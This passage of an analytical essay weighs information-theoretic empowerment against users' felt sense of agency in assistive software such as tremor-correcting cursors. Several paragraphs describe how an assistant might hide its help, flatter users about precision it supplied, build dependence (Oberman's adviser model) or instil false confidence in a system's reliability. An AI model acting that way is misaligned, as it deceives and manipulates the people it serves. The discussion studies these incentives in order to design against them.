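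The closest published view concerns empowerment in a different sense, often used in psychology and social work, that refers to people's confidence, understanding and participation. *Assessment of Sustainability Value and Dignified Well-Being in Inclusive Product Lifecycles* (2024) cites the psychologist Marc Zimmerman, who wrote in 1995 that empowerment does not require actual power or control, because in some contexts people may not want it. But Zimmerman's psychological empowerment also includes awareness of what helps or hinders one's goals, and efforts to reach them. A person could have all of that without feeling that a particular click was their own.

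A sentence in the mathematical literature seems to offer more direct support. Salge and colleagues write that an agent can reproduce its effects only if it is "aware of its control influence" and can sense it. They conclude that empowerment covers this ability as well as the control itself.

In the formula, however, sensing means only that the agent's sensors register different outcomes. If a person can see which of four targets the cursor has hit, they sense the outcome, and the formula gives the same result whether they think "I did that" or "the software did that". Salge and colleagues also intend the formula to apply to any agent, and mention the sugar concentration around a bacterium as an example. A bacterium can register sugar but presumably has no sense of agency.

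The phrase "aware of its control influence" may mean more than registering an outcome. To reproduce an effect, an agent has to know which of its actions caused it. That would be a reason to include the agent's beliefs about what its actions do, but not the experience of authorship, since a person can know exactly how a machine will respond to a movement and still feel that the machine is doing it.

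The argument's second premise is also doubtful. If a person with a tremor uses a corrected cursor to pay a bill, the bill is paid and the person chose to pay it. That can matter a great deal to them even if the click did not feel like their own.

A practical objection may be more serious. An assistant rewarded for felt control can earn the reward by giving the person more influence, but also by hiding its help. In the screen experiments, people who mostly didn't know about the help often reported more control with it. An assistant trained on such reports would learn to intervene where people don't notice. If it could talk, it might also learn to praise them for precision that came from its corrections.

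Requiring the control to be real as well as felt would not remove this incentive. If two corrections both provide 1.76 bits, the one people don't notice would still tend to receive the higher rating.

Oberman analyses a similar incentive in the advice model. The adviser earns a reward for the person's approval in each round, and its messages can also make the person rely on it more. The share of behaviour that follows the advice changes as follows:

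next share = (1 − δ) × current share + η × (1 − current share)

Here δ (delta) is how fast reliance fades, and η (eta) is how strongly a message builds it. Oberman gives engaging, flattering and dependence-building messages as examples of high η. If η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 10% of the time after one round, 18.5% after two, and eventually about two thirds of the time.

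Building reliance means giving up some reward now for more later, so it benefits the adviser only if the adviser gives later reward enough weight. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's best policy never builds reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does so in sessions of 16. Testing the system once before release would not reveal this, because the influence grows during use. Erasing the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, and a fixed cap on its influence limits how much guaranteed control the person loses. Neither measure restores what the person has already lost by being steered elsewhere.

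The adviser in Oberman's model seeks approval rather than ratings of control, and the model is deliberately simplified and uses no data from people. But it shows that an assistant can have a reason to try to make a good impression even when nobody intended it to. That reason may appear only in long use, whereas most experiments on the sense of agency lasted an hour or two.

### Computing capacity from beliefs

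People choose actions by the effects they expect, so an option they don't know about or don't believe in is of little use to them. One could therefore argue that a measure of usable control should take its probabilities from the person's beliefs, as Wilson and colleagues' subjective empowerment does. This approach handles learned helplessness well, because a person who believes that nothing they do makes a difference has a subjective empowerment of 0 bits, even if the machine obeys them perfectly.

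A theory of trust helps explain how such beliefs develop. Schoeller, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Trust as Extended Control*, start from active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to avoid surprises. In their account, trusting a machine means being confident about how it will respond to one's actions, which they describe as a sense of "virtual control" over it. Once drivers can predict the car well enough, they think of themselves as driving to Liverpool rather than driving a car.

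On this account, a correction could stop feeling foreign once the user learns to predict it, even if the software doesn't change. Feedback is essential, since people can't learn to predict a machine whose responses they don't perceive. Schoeller and colleagues developed the account from existing literature and describe their formulation as somewhat hypothetical. They don't report an experiment in which trust in a correcting machine increased the sense of agency.

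Active inference researchers sometimes use *sense of agency* differently from experimenters. Murray-Smith and colleagues mention the claim that agents built on active inference have a sense of agency, and explain that such agents compute a distribution over their own possible future actions. This calculation is close to subjective empowerment, and an agent could perform it without experiencing anything.

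Schoeller and colleagues reproduce a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that plots people's trust in a system against its actual trustworthiness. People who trust an unreliable system misuse it, and people who distrust a reliable one miss an opportunity. Users can likewise overestimate or underestimate their empowerment, but only underestimation looks bad when the measure relies on beliefs alone. Suppose a user wrongly thinks that the four-target software responds correctly only 40% of the time, which gives a subjective empowerment of 0.08 bits. If an assistant persuades them that the software never fails, without improving it at all, the figure rises to 2 bits, which is more than the 1.76 bits they really have.

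The obvious fix is to require accurate beliefs, which a designer would have to check one action at a time, by comparing where the user expects each aim to lead with where it actually leads. Comparing the two totals isn't enough. If the software shifts every aim by one target and the user believes it works normally, both totals are 1.76 bits, yet the user nearly always hits the wrong target.

Wilson and colleagues recognise the problem. Ideally, they would measure what they call true empowerment, meaning what an agent can actually do given its mistaken beliefs and its preferences, but they say they have no working definition of it.

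*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) offers a partial solution. Its robot keeps two estimates of how likely the person is to reach each goal. The first represents the person's own expectations, and the robot uses it to predict how they will act. The second is the robot's best estimate of what will happen when they act that way, and only this one counts towards their power. Confidence therefore adds to a person's power only if it leads them to act in ways that make them more likely to reach their goals.

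In their model, the person cautiously assumes that the robot will do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. The robot can therefore increase the person's power by making commitments, for instance by labelling its buttons properly or promising to respond to certain spoken commands in certain ways.

Suppose the person in the four-target example can either steer by hand, which succeeds 70% of the time, or switch on a correction mode, which succeeds 97% of the time. They pick whichever they expect to work better.

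| What the machine does | What the person uses | Real chance of hitting the intended target | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises nothing | Hand steering | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Commits to following the person's aim | Correction mode | 0.97 | 1.91 |
| Wins their trust, then picks targets at random | Correction mode | 0.25 | −2.00 |

The last row shows why false confidence wouldn't help, but it goes beyond what Heitzig and Potham model. Their robot makes a commitment by removing options from its own set of actions, so it cannot break a promise. They also say they chose the person's pessimism for the incentives it gives the robot, not for realism. A real user may believe a machine that has made no commitment, and the robot's estimate of what will happen may be wrong.

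### Keeping felt control separate

Even a perfect measure of accurate beliefs would give the highest score to someone who knows they control the cursor but still feels like a spectator. If feeling in control matters, either for its own sake or because it affects what people do, a designer can measure it separately from empowerment. The designer could then try to increase both, or require that the assistance never reduce the feeling below a set minimum.

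Collier and colleagues recommend something like a minimum for the user's sense of agency. They suggest choosing a level of assistance that maintains this sense and still performs close to the optimum, rather than a high level that performs best. In their experiment, people who got a lot of help sometimes took a nearly optimal path and still rated their agency above the neutral point of 3 out of 5. The researchers also warn that people who feel little agency over an assistive device may misuse it or stop using it. If so, a minimum could protect users' influence as well as their feeling of agency, because a device they have stopped using gives them no influence.

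It may seem simpler for a designer to combine the two quantities into one score, for example by multiplying bits by a rating. A person might rate their control at 7 out of 7 with the uncorrected cursor and 3 out of 7 with the corrected one.

| Setting | Empowerment (bits) | Product with ratings from 1 to 7 | Product with the same ratings renumbered 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.64 | 0.64 × 7 = 4.48 | 0.64 × 6 = 3.84 |
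| Correction | 1.76 | 1.76 × 3 = 5.28 | 1.76 × 2 = 3.52 |

The corrected cursor scores higher with the first numbering and the uncorrected one with the second, although the person has given the same answers. Multiplication makes sense only if zero on the rating scale means no felt control at all, and no scale in these experiments has such a zero. When people watched a circle stop by itself, they still rated their control at 32 out of 100 on average. The steps on a scale may also be unequal, so moving from 2 to 3 may not be the same gain as moving from 6 to 7.

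Milliseconds of binding are equal units of time, but nobody knows how much agency a millisecond represents. People also show some binding when a machine presses the button, so zero binding can't mark where agency begins. In the experiment with the smiling partner, binding seemed to grow while ratings fell, so a score based on binding could rise when a score based on ratings fell.

Bits do have a meaningful zero, at which the person's actions make no difference, but the number of bits depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that one can keep empowerment finite for continuous outcomes by dividing them into cells of a chosen size or assuming a certain amount of sensor noise. A person whose cursor follows their input exactly has 2 bits of empowerment over four regions of the screen and 4 bits over sixteen. An exchange rate of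 half a bit per rating point would therefore mean something different whenever the designer changed the grid.

If one setting gives a person more influence and also feels more like their own control, we can call it better without weighing one against the other. Oberman uses the same kind of ranking for power. A person who is wealthy but housebound and one who is poor but mobile each have an advantage the other lacks, so neither ranks higher without a further standard, such as what the person wants.

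Setting a minimum rating avoids the multiplication, but the designer still has to judge how much influence a user should give up to feel in control. If the minimum is 4 out of 7, a system rated 3 fails however many bits of empowerment it provides, and a system rated 7 gets no credit over one rated 4.

Users would also pick different minimums. When people tuned a robot arm for a second time, the uninjured participants reduced the help and those with spinal cord injuries increased it. The natural response is to let each person decide, and Murray-Smith and colleagues count the freedom to choose a system's level of autonomy as a likely feature of designs that maximise users' freedom. However, Collier and colleagues' experiment, in which the dial started at 0.5, suggests that people's choices depend on how the designer offers them. People also choose settings for reasons other than agency, such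 as effort and reliability.

Finally, a minimum leaves some incentive to hide help. An assistant can raise a user's rating from 3 to 4 by giving them back some influence or by hiding its help. To discourage hiding help, the designer could show people what their input would have done without it before asking for ratings.

### A correction that feels foreign and one that feels like skill

Two hypothetical people have the same tremor and use the same software. Each hits the intended target 70% of the time without help and 97% with it. The first can see the software pull the cursor, knows how well it works and rates their control at 2 out of 7. The second doesn't know the software exists, thinks they have a steady hand and rates their control at 6. The table counts influence as felt if the rating is at least 4.

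| Way of counting | Visible correction that feels foreign | Hidden correction that feels like skill |
|---|---|---|
| All causal control | 1.76 bits | 1.76 bits |
| Only felt control | 0 bits | 1.76 bits |
| Capacity computed from beliefs | 1.76 bits | 1.76 bits |
| Felt control kept separate | 1.76 bits, rating 2 | 1.76 bits, rating 6 |

None of these ways of counting favours the visible correction. Even requiring accurate beliefs does not favour it if the designer checks only what happens while the software is running. The second person is wrong about why they hit the target, but they correctly expect to hit it 97% of the time.

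The mistake shows up when the software is switched off. Both people then have 0.64 bits. The first expects this, but the second still expects to hit 97% of their targets, or 1.76 bits. The second person may therefore buy an ordinary mouse or turn down treatment for their tremor. A test of accuracy would catch this only if it also covered situations where the person has to manage without the machine. Heitzig and Potham's method could in principle do so, because it adds up power over time, but the robot's model would have to include those situations.

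Schoeller and colleagues suggest boredom as a sign that someone relies too much on a machine. Boredom would probably not reveal overreliance here, since a person who thinks they are doing all the pointing has no particular reason to be bored.

Counting only felt control is worst for the first person. It gives an assistant no credit for a correction that nearly triples that person's influence, and would favour switching to the hidden version. If Schoeller and colleagues are right, the correction may also feel less foreign after some weeks of practice. The count would then rise from 0 to 1.76 bits, even though the cursor responded to the person's aim exactly as before.

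Keeping felt control separate at least lets the designer see the first person's complaint. But requiring a rating of at least 4 would forbid the correction that the first person knows about and allow the one that the second person doesn't know about. The comparison would be fairer if the designer told the second person about the software and asked for a new rating. That rating might fall to 2, or it might hardly change, since computer assistance still increased the sense of agency in Inoue and colleagues' experiment after participants had learned about it. The designer could also ask the first person for another rating after a month of use before deciding to weaken the help.
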